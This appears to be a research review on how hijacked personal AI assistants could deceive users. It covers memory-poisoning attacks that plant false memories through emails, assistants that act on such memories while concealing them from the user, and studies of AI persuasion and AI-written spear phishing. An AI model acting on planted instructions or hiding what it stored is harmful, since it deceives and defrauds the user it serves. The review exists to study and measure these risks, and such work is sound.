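In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) planted false memories in a simulated office assistant, and about 98 percent of them were stored. The assistant handled one person's email and calendar, and processed five days of invented messages before the attacks. They tried 16 attack scenarios, five times each, on five memory systems from the research literature and four models, most of them small. Agents with long-term memory currently tend to keep every interaction, so the 98 percent mainly reflects that they don't select what to store. Only the two systems that transform incoming text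 before saving it stored less than 100 percent.

Makers have a reason to let assistants save freely. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes how eager saving and recalling helps an agent with long tasks but also gives attackers more openings. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that memory poisoning remains effective across different memory systems and model families.

A false memory is of little use to an attacker if the assistant tells the user about it. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts an attack as successful only if the assistant saves the false memory without mentioning it. The attacker sends a single email and gets no feedback. The paper's method, MemGhost, trains a language model to write such emails by having it practise on a simplified copy of a personal agent. The researchers tested MemGhost on 56 new cases.

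The main target was OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. When it ran on GPT-5.4 and checked the mail in the background, it stored the false memory in 96.4 percent of cases and never revealed the attack. Five kinds of hand-written attack failed to store anything in the memory of GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. An amateur who copies an old attack will probably fail against models like these, but someone who can train an attack model may succeed.

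### Recalling

The next table gives the rates, in percent, that Pulipaka and colleagues measured for each step. They tested recall and use separately from storage by putting false memories in storage and then starting a new conversation on a related subject. "Used" is the share of conversations in which the memory affected the assistant once it was in the context.

| Model | To change what it says: stored | Recalled | Used | To change what it does: stored | Recalled | Used |
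|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 94 | 42 | 97.0 | 98 | 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 92 | 54 | 91.5 | 96 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 91 | 69 | 6.5 | 94 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 90 | 83 | 67.0 | 95 | 89 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 91 | 78 | 81.0 | 95 | 82 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 | 95 | 85 | 88.5 | 95 | 80 |

Recall rarely failed when the conversation was on the relevant subject. On unrelated subjects, the software recalled only 3 to 8 percent of the conversational memories and 13 to 18 percent of the others. A false billing contact for the care home would therefore surface when Ruth asks about the fees, but seldom at other times. This suits a fraudster, who needs it only when she asks about the fees, and it gives her fewer chances to discover it. Some designs don't select memories at all. The researchers say ChatGPT puts every stored memory into the context, in which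 case recall cannot fail.

More attacks failed at this point in the memory systems that Torres and colleagues tested. With GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the software recalled the planted memory about 94 percent of the time on average. In the worst combination, it did so only 57 percent of the time, because a weaker model had garbled the content while saving it, so the memory no longer matched the user's question.

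A long delay between a hostile message and the user's disclosure of personal data seems to offer little protection. Piet, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo*, simulated an email assistant that reads one hostile message and then goes through 100 harmless sessions. The user then mentions something sensitive, such as her income or an illness, and the attack succeeds if the assistant emails those details to the attacker. The researchers tuned each attack automatically and tested it on four unseen cases for each of five topics. They assumed the attacker knows the assistant's standing instructions, tools and type of memory.

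With Gemini 3.1 Pro, between 80 and 100 percent of the attacks still worked after the 100 sessions, depending on the type of memory. The rate was 5 percent when the assistant had no memory, so the persistence came from the memory. Results varied more with GPT-5-mini, where 15 percent of attacks worked when it kept an explicit list of facts and 85 percent worked when a separate model distilled facts from each conversation. Emails tuned for GPT-5-mini also worked against the larger GPT-5 in 70 percent of cases when GPT-5 searched an archive of old conversations, but in 5 percent or fewer when it used the list or the distilled facts.

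These averages don't show how much the attacker depends on luck, since an outsider cannot control what a user talks about in the meantime. When the researchers shuffled the 100 harmless sessions 20 times, the success rate varied widely with the order. Against an assistant that kept its whole history in the context, the attacker had complete success with 14 of the 20 orders and far less with the other six.

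The attack in *Trojan Hippo* steals data, which fits the theft view, and doesn't use the user's secrets to deceive her. But the attacker needs no profile of her beforehand. He plants one instruction, and she later supplies the details herself when she is being most frank.

### Acting on the memory

Models often rely on a false memory once it is in the context. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, it changed what the assistant did in 60 to 89 percent of related tasks. In the full paper, *Hidden in Memory*, this range covers only memories that the software had already recalled, although the abstract listed by ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives it as a share of all stored memories. The researchers think such memories work because they look like useful background, such as a preference or a rule for doing a job. The model can follow the false memory and still seem to be doing what the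 user asked.

Claude almost never stored a memory meant to change its actions, but it followed 60 percent of these memories when they were already in its context. Its resistance came mostly from not storing such memories, which would not have protected a user whose assistant picked up a false memory another way, such as by importing a profile from another company's product.

In tests by Torres and colleagues, the planted memory changed the agent's behaviour about 60 percent of the time on average. In one scenario, an email claims that a colleague has a new address. When the user later asks the agent to write to that colleague, it writes to the attacker. Such false facts are also hard to spot. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to look for prompt injection, it caught 85 percent of the attacks phrased as commands but only 6 percent of those phrased as descriptions or polite requests. This supports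 the suspicion that an outsider may have more success with subtle deception than with an explicit order to steal.

*MEMORY Wins All* (Seo, Choi and colleagues, 2027) reports even higher rates, but under an assumption that favors the attacker more. The user has installed an add-on, made by the attacker, that summarizes social media. The attacker also posts comments that express an opinion but contain no instructions, and the add-on ensures that they enter the agent's memory.

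Across six smaller models, 97.9 percent of later answers took the attacker's side after an attack, compared with 17.9 percent without one. The stronger GPT-5.5 had a higher baseline, and its share rose from 41.8 to 91.0 percent, a gain of about 49 percentage points. Much of the effect depended on the add-on. In a test on one model, the agreement rate was only 3 to 22 percent when the add-on neither picked out the attacker's comments nor stored them in a special form.

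In the same experiment, the model usually resisted false memories that contradicted what it had learned in training. When the researchers planted memories that supported well-known conspiracy claims about historical events, only 28 percent of its answers agreed with the claims. The figure rose to 63 percent when they replaced the recognizable names with invented ones. A private fraud resembles the case with the invented names, because no model learned in training who bills the families at one care home in Ottawa. Ruth's own records might contradict the false memory, though. A detailed profile could then protect her if the assistant checks the old invoices before it answers, but none of these experiments tested that.

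Poisoned memories also affected what the agent wrote on the user's behalf. When Seo and colleagues had it draft emails for users who expressed no opinion, at least 93 percent of the drafts favored the attacker's position. When users had stated the opposite position, the agent still usually weakened their view if it ran on GPT-5.5. Recipients would take the opinion in such emails for the user's own.

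An assistant can also mislead its user with bad advice. Security researchers at Cisco, which like Radware sells security products, poisoned the memory of Claude Code. The tool then recommended insecure ways of handling a program's secrets as if they were good practice, without any warning. Anthropic has since changed where the tool places user memories, so that they no longer have the same authority as Anthropic's instructions.

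### From single steps to a whole attack

Losses at each step add up. For GPT-5.4 and memories meant to change what it says, multiplying the three rates in the table gives

$$0.994 \times 0.94 \times 0.42 \approx 0.39$$

so an attack that almost always gets its memory stored would change the assistant's answer about 39 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and memories meant to change what it does, the same calculation gives just under 4 percent. When Pulipaka and colleagues calculated success for the whole sequence, the rates ranged from 41.0 to 73.9 percent for conversation and from 3.0 to 66.0 percent for actions, depending on the model. On unrelated subjects they never exceeded 5 percent.

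The researchers also tried some attacks by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22 of 25. These attacks had already worked in the laboratory, so the results confirm that real products were vulnerable, but not how often attacks succeed in general.

Zhang and colleagues report a higher rate for the whole sequence. GPT-5.4 stored the memory without mentioning it and later acted on it in 87.5 percent of their cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 71.4 percent. However, they had selected these cases by writing 200 false memories, putting each one directly into an agent's memory, and keeping only the 108 that changed its behaviour. If the other 92 would always have failed, GPT-5.4's rate would be about 47 percent of the original 200, which is much closer to what Pulipaka and colleagues found.

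The 87.5 percent also applies only to mail that the agent checked on its own. When the user asked it to check the inbox, the attack's success rate fell to 75.0 percent with GPT-5.4 and 48.2 percent with Claude, partly because the agent sometimes mentioned what it had saved. When the user also asked it to report what it had checked and done, the rate for GPT-5.4 dropped to 1.8 percent, or one case in 56. The agent still stored most of the false memories, but it nearly always told the user. Claude's rate fell less, to 23.2 percent. Few people would think to ask for a report every time, and nobody is there to ask when an assistant goes through mail overnight.

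None of these percentages can be used directly as the control factor $c$, the chance that an outsider gains control in one attempt. The tests begin when the assistant reads the hostile message, and the mail came from simulated mailboxes or the researchers' own server without passing through a commercial spam filter. Many people's assistants also have no access to their mail or keep no memory. As a made-up example, suppose that an outsider emails 1,000 people, a tenth of them have a suitable assistant, half of the emails to those people get past the filter, and 40 percent of the remaining attacks work. The outsider would then control 20 assistants, or 2 percent of the number of people emailed, which may be enough for a cheap, automated attack.

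The headline rates may overstate the current risk, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since these tests. The rates also come from assistants without the special defences that several of the teams later tried, some of which stopped nearly all attacks. But the rates may understate the risk in another way, because the researchers mostly gave attackers only one message, whereas a real attacker can try again.

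### Cases outside the laboratory

Businesses already try to plant memories in strangers' assistants. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that its security researchers had examined 60 days of links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found 50 different requests, from 31 companies, that told the assistant to remember the company, typically as a trusted source. The companies hid these requests behind buttons that offered an AI summary of a page. Clicking a button opens the user's own assistant with the request already filled in. All 31 companies were real businesses rather than scammers, and one sold security products. Anyone can get ready-made tools for building such buttons.

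This is a count of attempts, and Microsoft did not establish how many assistants saved anything. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time. The requests were the same for everyone who clicked, so they used no personal knowledge. They fit the laboratory finding that product promotion is among the easiest things to plant. Several came from health and finance sites, where a slanted recommendation could seriously harm someone, but the cases of harm Microsoft describes are hypothetical.

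Criminals have taken over assistant accounts by ordinary theft. Montti (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Hackers Are Stealing Claude Sessions To Hijack Accounts*, reported that hackers were using stolen login sessions to get into Claude accounts and use up what the owners had paid for. Someone inside an account can presumably also read its chats and memories, but the warning was about the stolen usage. Torres and colleagues cite another case, in which hackers seized Instagram accounts in 2026 by tricking Meta's AI support chatbot into giving them access. That chatbot was not anyone's personal assistant, and the hackers deceived it rather than the account owners.

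None of these papers, company reports and news articles describes a real case in which a hijacked assistant used its user's profile to deceive that user. The closest is Radware's demonstration, which had no real victims. Real cases may have gone undetected, however. Microsoft could find the promotional requests because they were in links and used nearly the same wording each time. A tailored deception would appear only in one user's private conversation, as a plausible answer to that user's question, and a user who believed it would have no reason to report it.

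## Whether knowing a person makes an AI more persuasive

An outsider who controls Ruth Halloran's assistant will often still have to talk her into something. He can have the assistant tailor its argument to her life or use the same argument it would use on anyone. The profile view predicts that the tailored argument will work clearly better, while the channel view predicts little difference. Several teams have compared the two approaches in randomized trials, mostly about political opinions, and the results conflict.

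### Early trials

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz et al., 2024) tested advertisements and appeals that ChatGPT wrote to suit people's personality, politics or moral values. Across seven small studies with 1,788 people in total, these messages had more influence than messages it had not personalized.

In the same year, Hackenburg and Margetts tested political messages on 8,587 people and found no such gain. GPT-4 wrote each person's message with or without access to their demographic and political details. Opinions shifted by an average of 4.83 percentage points with the details and 6.20 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

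Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate online against either GPT-4 or another person. In the final figures, published in 2025 in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, the odds that participants moved toward their opponent's position were 81.2 percent higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with their answers to a demographic survey than when it was a human without them. This comparison changes both the opponent and the information, so it doesn't isolate the effect of personalization. GPT-4 without the survey answers was not reliably more persuasive than a human, which suggests that the answers helped but doesn't show by how much.

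### Political opinions

A cleaner test keeps the persuader the same and changes only the information it has about each person. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments in the United States, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on politics in schools with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against the view each participant had expressed. Some participants read a generic message, while others read one that GPT-4 wrote after being given their age, religion, occupation, income, home town, party and other survey answers, with instructions not to mention those details openly.

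Tailored and generic messages both moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and the tailored ones had no clear advantage. The experiments could reliably detect a difference of about 2 points, so they might have missed a smaller one. The researchers also had a language model reduce each message to its main argument, and the tailored and generic arguments largely overlapped. GPT-4 had used the personal details mostly to change how it presented its arguments.

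The 2025 trial by Hackenburg and colleagues was large enough to measure a smaller gain. It collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people in Britain, some of whom took part more than once, and covered 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, explained their view in writing, and then talked with a model that tried to change it. The simplest form of personalization gave the model the person's rating and explanation. More elaborate forms added nine facts, such as age, education, party and trust in AI, and used them to train the model or to choose among its draft replies.

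The table compares how much personalization and other methods increased the models' persuasiveness, in points on the 100-point agreement scale. The training in the last two rows used a second model that had learned from earlier conversations to predict which of several draft replies would change someone's mind most.

| Change to the AI | Persuasion effect without it | Added by the change |
|---|---|---|
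| Information about the person | 8.5 | 0.43 |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.29 |
| Persuasion training, open models | 7.3 | 2.32 |
| Persuasion training, leading commercial models | 9.8 | 0.63 |

Personalization raised the persuasive effect by about a twentieth, and no method of personalizing added more than 1 point. Training a model to persuade appears to add far more than personalization, but mainly on open models. On the commercial models most people use, it added only slightly more than personalization did. The developer's own training mattered more. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024.

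The 0.43 points also measure only part of the value of knowing someone. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and even a model that started with no information could read everything the person wrote and ask questions. The trial therefore measured how much a few facts add when the model has them in advance, and it had no comparison group of people who told the model nothing.

The two trials also had different results on whether conversation persuades better than a single message. Argyle and colleagues found that six turns of direct argument persuaded about as well as a single message, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message, depending on the model. If the larger trial is right, a hijacked assistant would be more persuasive than a written message even without using personal knowledge, since it can answer Ruth's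 objections as she raises them.

### The quantity of information

To explain why the instruction to use facts worked so well, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Each additional claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points in the persuasion effect. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasion that their experimental conditions produced, and for 75 percent among commercial models.

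When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. But the inaccuracy does not seem to have made it more persuasive. When the researchers told an open model to make things up, it was no more persuasive than when they gave it the ordinary instruction to use facts. This offers limited reassurance about fraud, where the outsider may need only one false claim, such as an account number, among many true ones.

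*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments comparing AI with skilled people, who might be expected to read their listeners better. The experiments collected 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. On British policy questions, an AI instructed to supply information moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. The debaters had researched the issues in advance and could win cash prizes.

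The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI and see which of their own conversations had worked and what the AI would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. Normally the AI answered in less than a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters had taken about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to a similar speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

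That is good evidence that the AI's advantage depended on how much it could write and how fast, but weaker evidence that the claims themselves persuaded people, because the limits changed other things too. People who talked with the slower AI felt they had learned less and found its arguments weaker, but they also felt less understood and enjoyed the conversation less. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted the persuasion effect very closely. The researchers acknowledge that more claims could persuade by adding up, by making it more likely that one suits the listener, or just by making the case look strong.

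Making many claims may help an AI persuade because one of them happens to suit the listener. If so, it partly substitutes for knowing the listener, since an AI that can offer Ruth 37 claims has less need to know in advance which one will persuade her.

The AI was also more persuasive than professional canvassers when participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, those who had talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more, and those who had talked with the canvassers gave 6.6 pence more. Most of the effect on political opinions had worn off when the researchers asked again five to ten months later, but that would matter little to a fraudster, since a payment takes only a few minutes.

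All the persuaders in these experiments were strangers to the people they persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the AI's advantage over human persuaders may not hold when the audience already knows and trusts the human. For the same reason, the experiments cannot show how much more persuasive an AI would be to someone who had been confiding in it for a year.

### A flood budget and three stocks

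Most people do not consult an assistant mainly to have their political views challenged, so trials on practical choices are also relevant. Two such trials from 2026, both using OpenAI's GPT-5.4, reached opposite conclusions about whether tailoring makes an AI more persuasive.

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) invented a city that was planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. The 407 British participants first decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts. They then questioned an assistant, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It used the same prepared arguments with everyone, but for some participants it explained them with analogies and terms from their job, field of study or hobbies. The researchers also made its tone either neutral or warm, with praise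 and emojis.

The neutral assistant without tailoring reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding either tailoring or warmth alone weakened this effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. Adding both left the effect about as strong as the neutral, untailored assistant's, but no stronger. In every group, 54 to 60 percent of people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, and neither tailoring nor warmth detectably changed that share.

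Tailoring may have hurt because it added material irrelevant to the decision. The tailored answers were about 21 words longer, and an analogy from someone's hobby doesn't help them judge whether a flood budget is too large. The assistant also said it was explaining things "based on your background", and participants in the tailored groups knew beforehand that it would. Yazan and colleagues suggest that this may have made the assistant seem to be trying to persuade participants, but they did not test either explanation.

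Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, found a large effect in the other direction. They asked 240 Americans with investing experience to rank three drug companies as long-term investments. The companies were real, but the researchers had removed their names, and reasonable people could rank them in any order. Each participant then talked with an AI that argued for a particular ranking, and ranked the companies again afterwards.

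This design resembles a hijacking in one respect. The researchers assigned the AI its ranking in advance, without regard to the participant's interests, and the AI presented the ranking as its own judgment. Participants learned this only at the end.

For half of the participants, the AI tied its arguments to their circumstances and values. It had their age group, occupation, income, household, location and several other survey answers, and it had to use at least one concrete fact about their life in every reply. For example, it might connect a company's steady earnings to the years someone had left before retirement. Separately, for half of the participants, the AI matched its tone, punctuation and reply length to their personality. It used the same evidence about the companies throughout, so extra information about them is unlikely to explain the results.

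Of the 120 people who heard arguments tied to their circumstances, 71 (59.2 percent) changed their ranking, compared with 42 of the other 120 (35.0 percent). Matching the style raised the share from 40.8 to 53.3 percent, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. Their published totals imply the following numbers for the four groups.

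| | Circumstances not used | Circumstances used |
|---|---|---|
| Plain style | 16 of 60 (26.7%) | 33 of 60 (55.0%) |
| Matched style | 26 of 60 (43.3%) | 38 of 60 (63.3%) |
| Both styles | 42 of 120 (35.0%) | 71 of 120 (59.2%) |

The trial had only 60 people in each group, so it cannot rule out that style matters too. Among people whose circumstances the AI did not use, ten more changed their ranking when the AI matched their style than when it did not.

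### Two odds ratios from one trial

When the AI in the stock trial used people's circumstances, 71 changed their ranking and 49 did not, so the odds of a change were 71/49, or about 1.45. Without the circumstances, the odds were 42/78, or about 0.54. The odds ratio is therefore

$$\frac{71/49}{42/78} \approx 2.69$$

although only 1.7 times as many people changed their ranking. Rahman and colleagues report 2.76 instead of 2.69, because their statistical model also takes the style of the replies into account. In the table, the odds ratio is 3.36 among people who heard the plain style and 2.26 among those who heard the matched style. The model in effect multiplies the two and takes the square root:

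$$\sqrt{3.36 \times 2.26} \approx 2.76$$

The paper also reports an odds ratio of 2.04 for how far people moved toward the AI's ranking, which is a different outcome, so this is not a lower estimate of the same effect. The researchers measured the distance between two rankings by counting how many places each company would have to move and adding these up. Suppose the AI argues for the order A, B, C, and a participant starts with C, B, A. Companies A and C are each two places off, so the distance is 4. If she changes her order to B, C, A, the distance is still 4, because A is two places off and B and C are each one place off. If she changes it to B, A, C instead, the distance falls to 2, and she has moved 2 toward the AI.

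The model estimates that the odds of people moving at least a given amount were 2.04 times as high when their circumstances were used, and it assumes that this ratio is the same for every amount. An outsider who wants Ruth to choose one particular lender should care more about this figure than about 2.76, which also counts changes that don't help him.

Both ratios are uncertain, with 95 percent intervals of 1.62 to 4.68 for any change of ranking and 1.23 to 3.38 for movement toward the AI. A larger repeat of the trial might well find a smaller effect.

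Personal arguments led more people to reorder the list, but another result from the same trial is a reason for more caution. Participants, who invested no real money, also rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to invest in each company. The AI moved these ratings toward its favourite and away from its last choice by a combined 27.4 points when it did not use people's circumstances and 27.6 points when it did. Personal arguments therefore did not make people noticeably keener to buy what the AI recommended.

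### Why the trials disagree

Personalization can help only if people differ in what persuades them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI can argue for a policy on grounds of cost or fairness. The cost argument moves half of the audience by 10 points and the other half by 6, and the fairness argument does the reverse. An AI that uses one argument for everybody gets an average of 8 points. An AI that always picks the right one gets 10. If what it knows about people leads it to the right argument 70 percent of the time, the average is

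$$0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 6 = 8.8$$

so personal knowledge gains 0.8 points. If the cost argument were the better one for everybody, the gain would be zero however much the AI knew.

Hackenburg and colleagues took the small gain from personalization in their 2025 trial as support for theories that people respond to political arguments in much the same way. That is plausible, but the gain would also be small if facts such as age and party were a weak guide to which argument will work on a person. Yazan and colleagues cite a related argument by Teeny and Matz that personalizing on demographic traits should have little effect on people who don't attach much importance to those traits.

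The kind of fact also seems to matter. Someone's age, income and household affect how much investment risk they can afford, so an argument that uses those facts gives them a relevant reason, whereas their hobby has no bearing on a flood budget. This would explain why the stock trial found a gain and the flood trial a loss. However, it is only an inference from two trials that differed in many other ways. The stock trial also used all its facts together, so nobody can tell which of them mattered.

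The difference between political belief and practical choice doesn't fully explain the conflicting results. People have usually heard the arguments about immigration before and may have settled views, which could leave little room for tailoring. But tailoring did not help in the flood trial either, where participants had no earlier opinion about the invented city. The two practical trials used the same model, and the AI openly mentioned personal facts in both, so neither factor explains why their results differed.

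The difference in what the comparison groups received matters more. In the political trial by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving the model a person's starting opinion and reasons counted as personalization. In the stock trial, the AI had each participant's starting ranking and reasons in every group, including the untailored comparison groups. By the political trial's standard, all of these participants talked with a personalized AI. The rise from 35.0 to 59.2 percent is the additional effect of giving the AI participants' circumstances and values and having it use them in every reply.

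Some well-known results lack a suitable comparison group. Costello and colleagues persuaded people out of conspiracy beliefs through conversations, but as Yazan and colleagues point out, these were all personalized, so the experiment cannot show whether personalization was responsible. Lin and colleagues ran three experiments on voters, and personalization was identified as the most effective strategy in an analysis afterwards. They then ran a fourth experiment in which some people received answers without personalization, and found no significant difference.

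Finally, the trials measured different outcomes, and even within one trial, tailoring can affect one outcome but not another. In the stock trial, tailoring changed rankings but not the ratings from 0 to 100, which are the measure most like those in the political trials. In the flood trial, it changed a rating from 0 to 100 but not the decisions.

### Survey answers and private messages

In these trials, the AI learned about each person beforehand from a short survey. Ruth's assistant has her sent mail, her calendar and a record of what she asks about late at night. How much does this extra information affect its ability to persuade her?

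The trials are a fair guide to what a stranger could do with a marketing profile. The political results suggest that an outsider who knew only that Ruth is 46, is a bookkeeper and lives in Ottawa would gain little from having her assistant tailor its arguments to her. Argyle and colleagues acknowledge that some hard-to-obtain background information might have worked better than the demographic answers they used.

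An outsider could use private messages to choose better between existing arguments, or to find a new one. In the example with the two arguments, choosing better raises the share of correct choices from 70 percent toward 100 percent, which raises the average from 8.8 points to at most 10. But the outsider could also find an argument that would work on hardly anyone else. "Settle this today and Gordon need never hear about it" would mean nothing to most people in a survey, but it might move Ruth a great deal. A trial that gives its AI only general categories cannot detect this second kind of gain.

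The finding about quantity of information also applies differently to a private matter. Knowing the listener adds few facts to a debate about immigration, but the facts that would make a false bill for the care fees believable are in Ruth's mailbox. The political trials varied personalization and density of information separately, but in Ruth's case, using her profile is how the assistant would supply dense information.

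Real profiles may also work less well than survey answers. A survey answer is usually correct and up to date, because the person gave it minutes earlier. Rahman and colleagues note that real systems may infer facts about people from their history, and that these inferences can be wrong or incomplete. Their own AI had a short list of facts and instructions about which ones to use at each stage of the conversation. A hijacked assistant would have to pick a few useful facts from thousands of messages. If it picked badly, its personal references might make it less convincing, as the flood assistant's did.

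The people in the trials had also knowingly supplied the facts for a study, and then talked with an unfamiliar chatbot. Ruth told her assistant about the tax return because she wanted help. If it later mentions her late filing in an answer about a loan, she may take that as a sign that it understands her situation, or she may find it strange. The trials give little basis for predicting how she would react.

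None of these trials compared the same planted advice with and without a profile built over months of ordinary use, with real money at stake.

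## Whether personal details make people click, pay or reveal secrets

Phishing trials resemble fraud more closely than the trials on opinions and choices do, because researchers usually send people deceptive messages without telling them which ones are deceptive. The sender is nearly always a stranger or someone posing as an acquaintance, so the results apply more directly to deceiving Gordon Pell than to deceiving Ruth Halloran through her own assistant.

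### A friend's name

In April 2005, researchers emailed students at Indiana University a link, posing as a friend of each student. They had identified these friends from public pages on social networks. The link led to a site with a prompt for the student's university password, though the site's address plainly did not belong to the university. *Social Phishing* (Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues, 2005) reports that 349 of 487 students (72 percent) entered a valid password. When the same message came from an invented person with a university email address, 15 of 94 (16 percent) did.

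Only the apparent sender differed, so tailored wording cannot explain the gap of 56 percentage points. The result fits both the profile view and the channel view. The students trusted the friend, but a stranger first had to find out who the friend was, and needed no other personal detail.

Because of a programming error, another 260 students received a message that they had supposedly written to someone else, and 53 percent still gave their passwords. Familiar names may persuade people even when the story around them makes no sense. However, the experiment is more than twenty years old and the students were aged 18 to 24, so 72 percent is a poor forecast for a roofing firm today.

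The effect of the channel is less clear. In *Unpacking Spear Phishing Susceptibility*, Benenson, Gassmann and Landwirth (2017) sent 1,255 participants, mostly students, a message from a fictitious person with a link to photos of a New Year's Eve party. Of those who got it by email, 20 percent clicked, compared with 42.5 percent on Facebook. But the researchers did not assign the channel at random, and their earlier study had found the reverse, with 56 percent clicking by email and 38 percent on Facebook. They suspect, without direct evidence, that email did better in the earlier study because those messages greeted people by first name.

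Of the 117 participants who said they had clicked, 34 percent said they were curious, 27 percent thought the message fitted their New Year's Eve, and 16 percent thought they knew the sender, who had a very common German name. Of those who did not click, 39 percent explained that the message didn't match how they had spent the evening. Everyone on a given channel received the same message, so it succeeded partly by luck. An outsider who could read people's calendars would know whose evening it fitted and could send it to them.

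### Emails that AI tailors from public pages

Spear phishing is sending a fraudulent message written for one particular person. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (USENIX Security 2026), Czybik, Kouam and colleagues used AI to send such messages to staff at the Technical University of Braunschweig, which employs 7,741 people. Their software searched the web for each person's email address, condensed up to five pages into a profile, and wrote an email based on it, often a conference invitation or an offer to collaborate.

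The tailored emails had a click rate of 10.0 percent, compared with 3.7 percent for a generic survey invitation written by GPT-4o and 4.1 percent for a generic password notice written by people. According to the paper, AI personalization almost triples the click rate. A phishing researcher who wrote to 100 people individually, using the same kind of public information, got a click rate of 24.2 percent.

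That overstates what the personal details added. The software found public information about 4,010 of the staff and none about the other 3,731. Only people with public information could receive a tailored email. Most of the generic emails went to people without any, who may handle email differently. About a sixth of the messages to people without public information never arrived, compared with 4 percent of the tailored ones, so some of the addresses that did accept mail may have belonged to people who rarely read it.

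The researchers also sent generic messages to 600 people who did have public information about them, which allows a fairer comparison. The table shows clicks as a share of delivered messages.

| Public information found | Tailored by AI | Generic, by AI | Generic, by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 7 of 92 (7.6%) | 3 of 91 (3.3%) |
| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 6 of 83 (7.2%) | 6 of 98 (6.1%) |
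| Most | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 5 of 89 (5.6%) | 5 of 94 (5.3%) |
| All three groups | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 18 of 264 (6.8%) | 14 of 283 (4.9%) |
| None | not sent | 47 of 1,471 (3.2%) | 65 of 1,635 (4.0%) |

Some of these totals differ from the published ones. The paper's 10.0 percent is a share of messages sent, while the 3.7 and 4.1 percent beside it are shares of messages delivered. As a share of messages delivered, the tailored emails' click rate was 10.4 percent, so the inconsistency slightly understates their advantage. The choice of comparison group matters much more. Among people with public information, the tailored emails got 1.5 times as many clicks as the AI's generic message and 2.1 times as many as the other generic message. With the two generic messages pooled, 32 of 547 people clicked, or 5.9 percent. The tailored emails' advantage then falls from nearly triple to about 1.8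 times, a gain of 4.5 percentage points with a 95 percent interval of roughly 2 to 7.

Even that gain may not come entirely from personal details, because the personalized emails were conference invitations and the generic one was a password notice. Staff may also have learned to recognize the password notice, since it closely resembled messages from the university's earlier phishing training. A better control would have been one well-written conference invitation, sent unchanged to everyone.

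Tailoring roughly doubled the click rate for most people, from 6.0 to 12.4 percent, but for those with the most public information it rose only from 5.5 to 6.3 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. This is puzzling if personal details make people click. Czybik and colleagues think that the models paraphrased long profiles more loosely, so the emails lost the concrete details that make a message convincing. Their evidence for this is weak, because the typical email reused 17 percent of the words in a long profile and 18 percent of those in a shorter one, so emails based on long profiles may well have reused more words in total.

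Recipients with more information online may also have differed from the others. A professor with a long web page, for example, probably gets conference invitations from strangers every week and deletes them. The trial cannot separate these explanations, but more information about a person did not lead to more clicks.

The human expert spent five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing, and got a click rate of 24.2 percent, more than twice the AI's 10.4 percent. This suggests that the AI had enough information to do better. There was only one expert, with 99 delivered emails, but the gap is too large to be chance. The AI models were small enough to run on the researchers' own hardware and far weaker than today's leading ones. A current model might choose details as well as the expert did, which would make the 10.4 percent figure out of date.

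The absolute rates are probably also low because the university told staff, a week before the first emails went out, that a phishing exercise was coming and asked them to delete anything suspicious. The researchers bypassed the university's spam filter for the trial, but it would not have helped much, since it flagged only one of 3,949 emails in a separate test.

### A comparison with old spam

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) found far higher click rates. Its 101 participants, recruited mostly around universities, had agreed to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails. Emails written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet got clicks from 54 percent of recipients, the same share as emails written by human experts. The rate was 56 percent when people corrected the AI's drafts and 12 percent in the control group.

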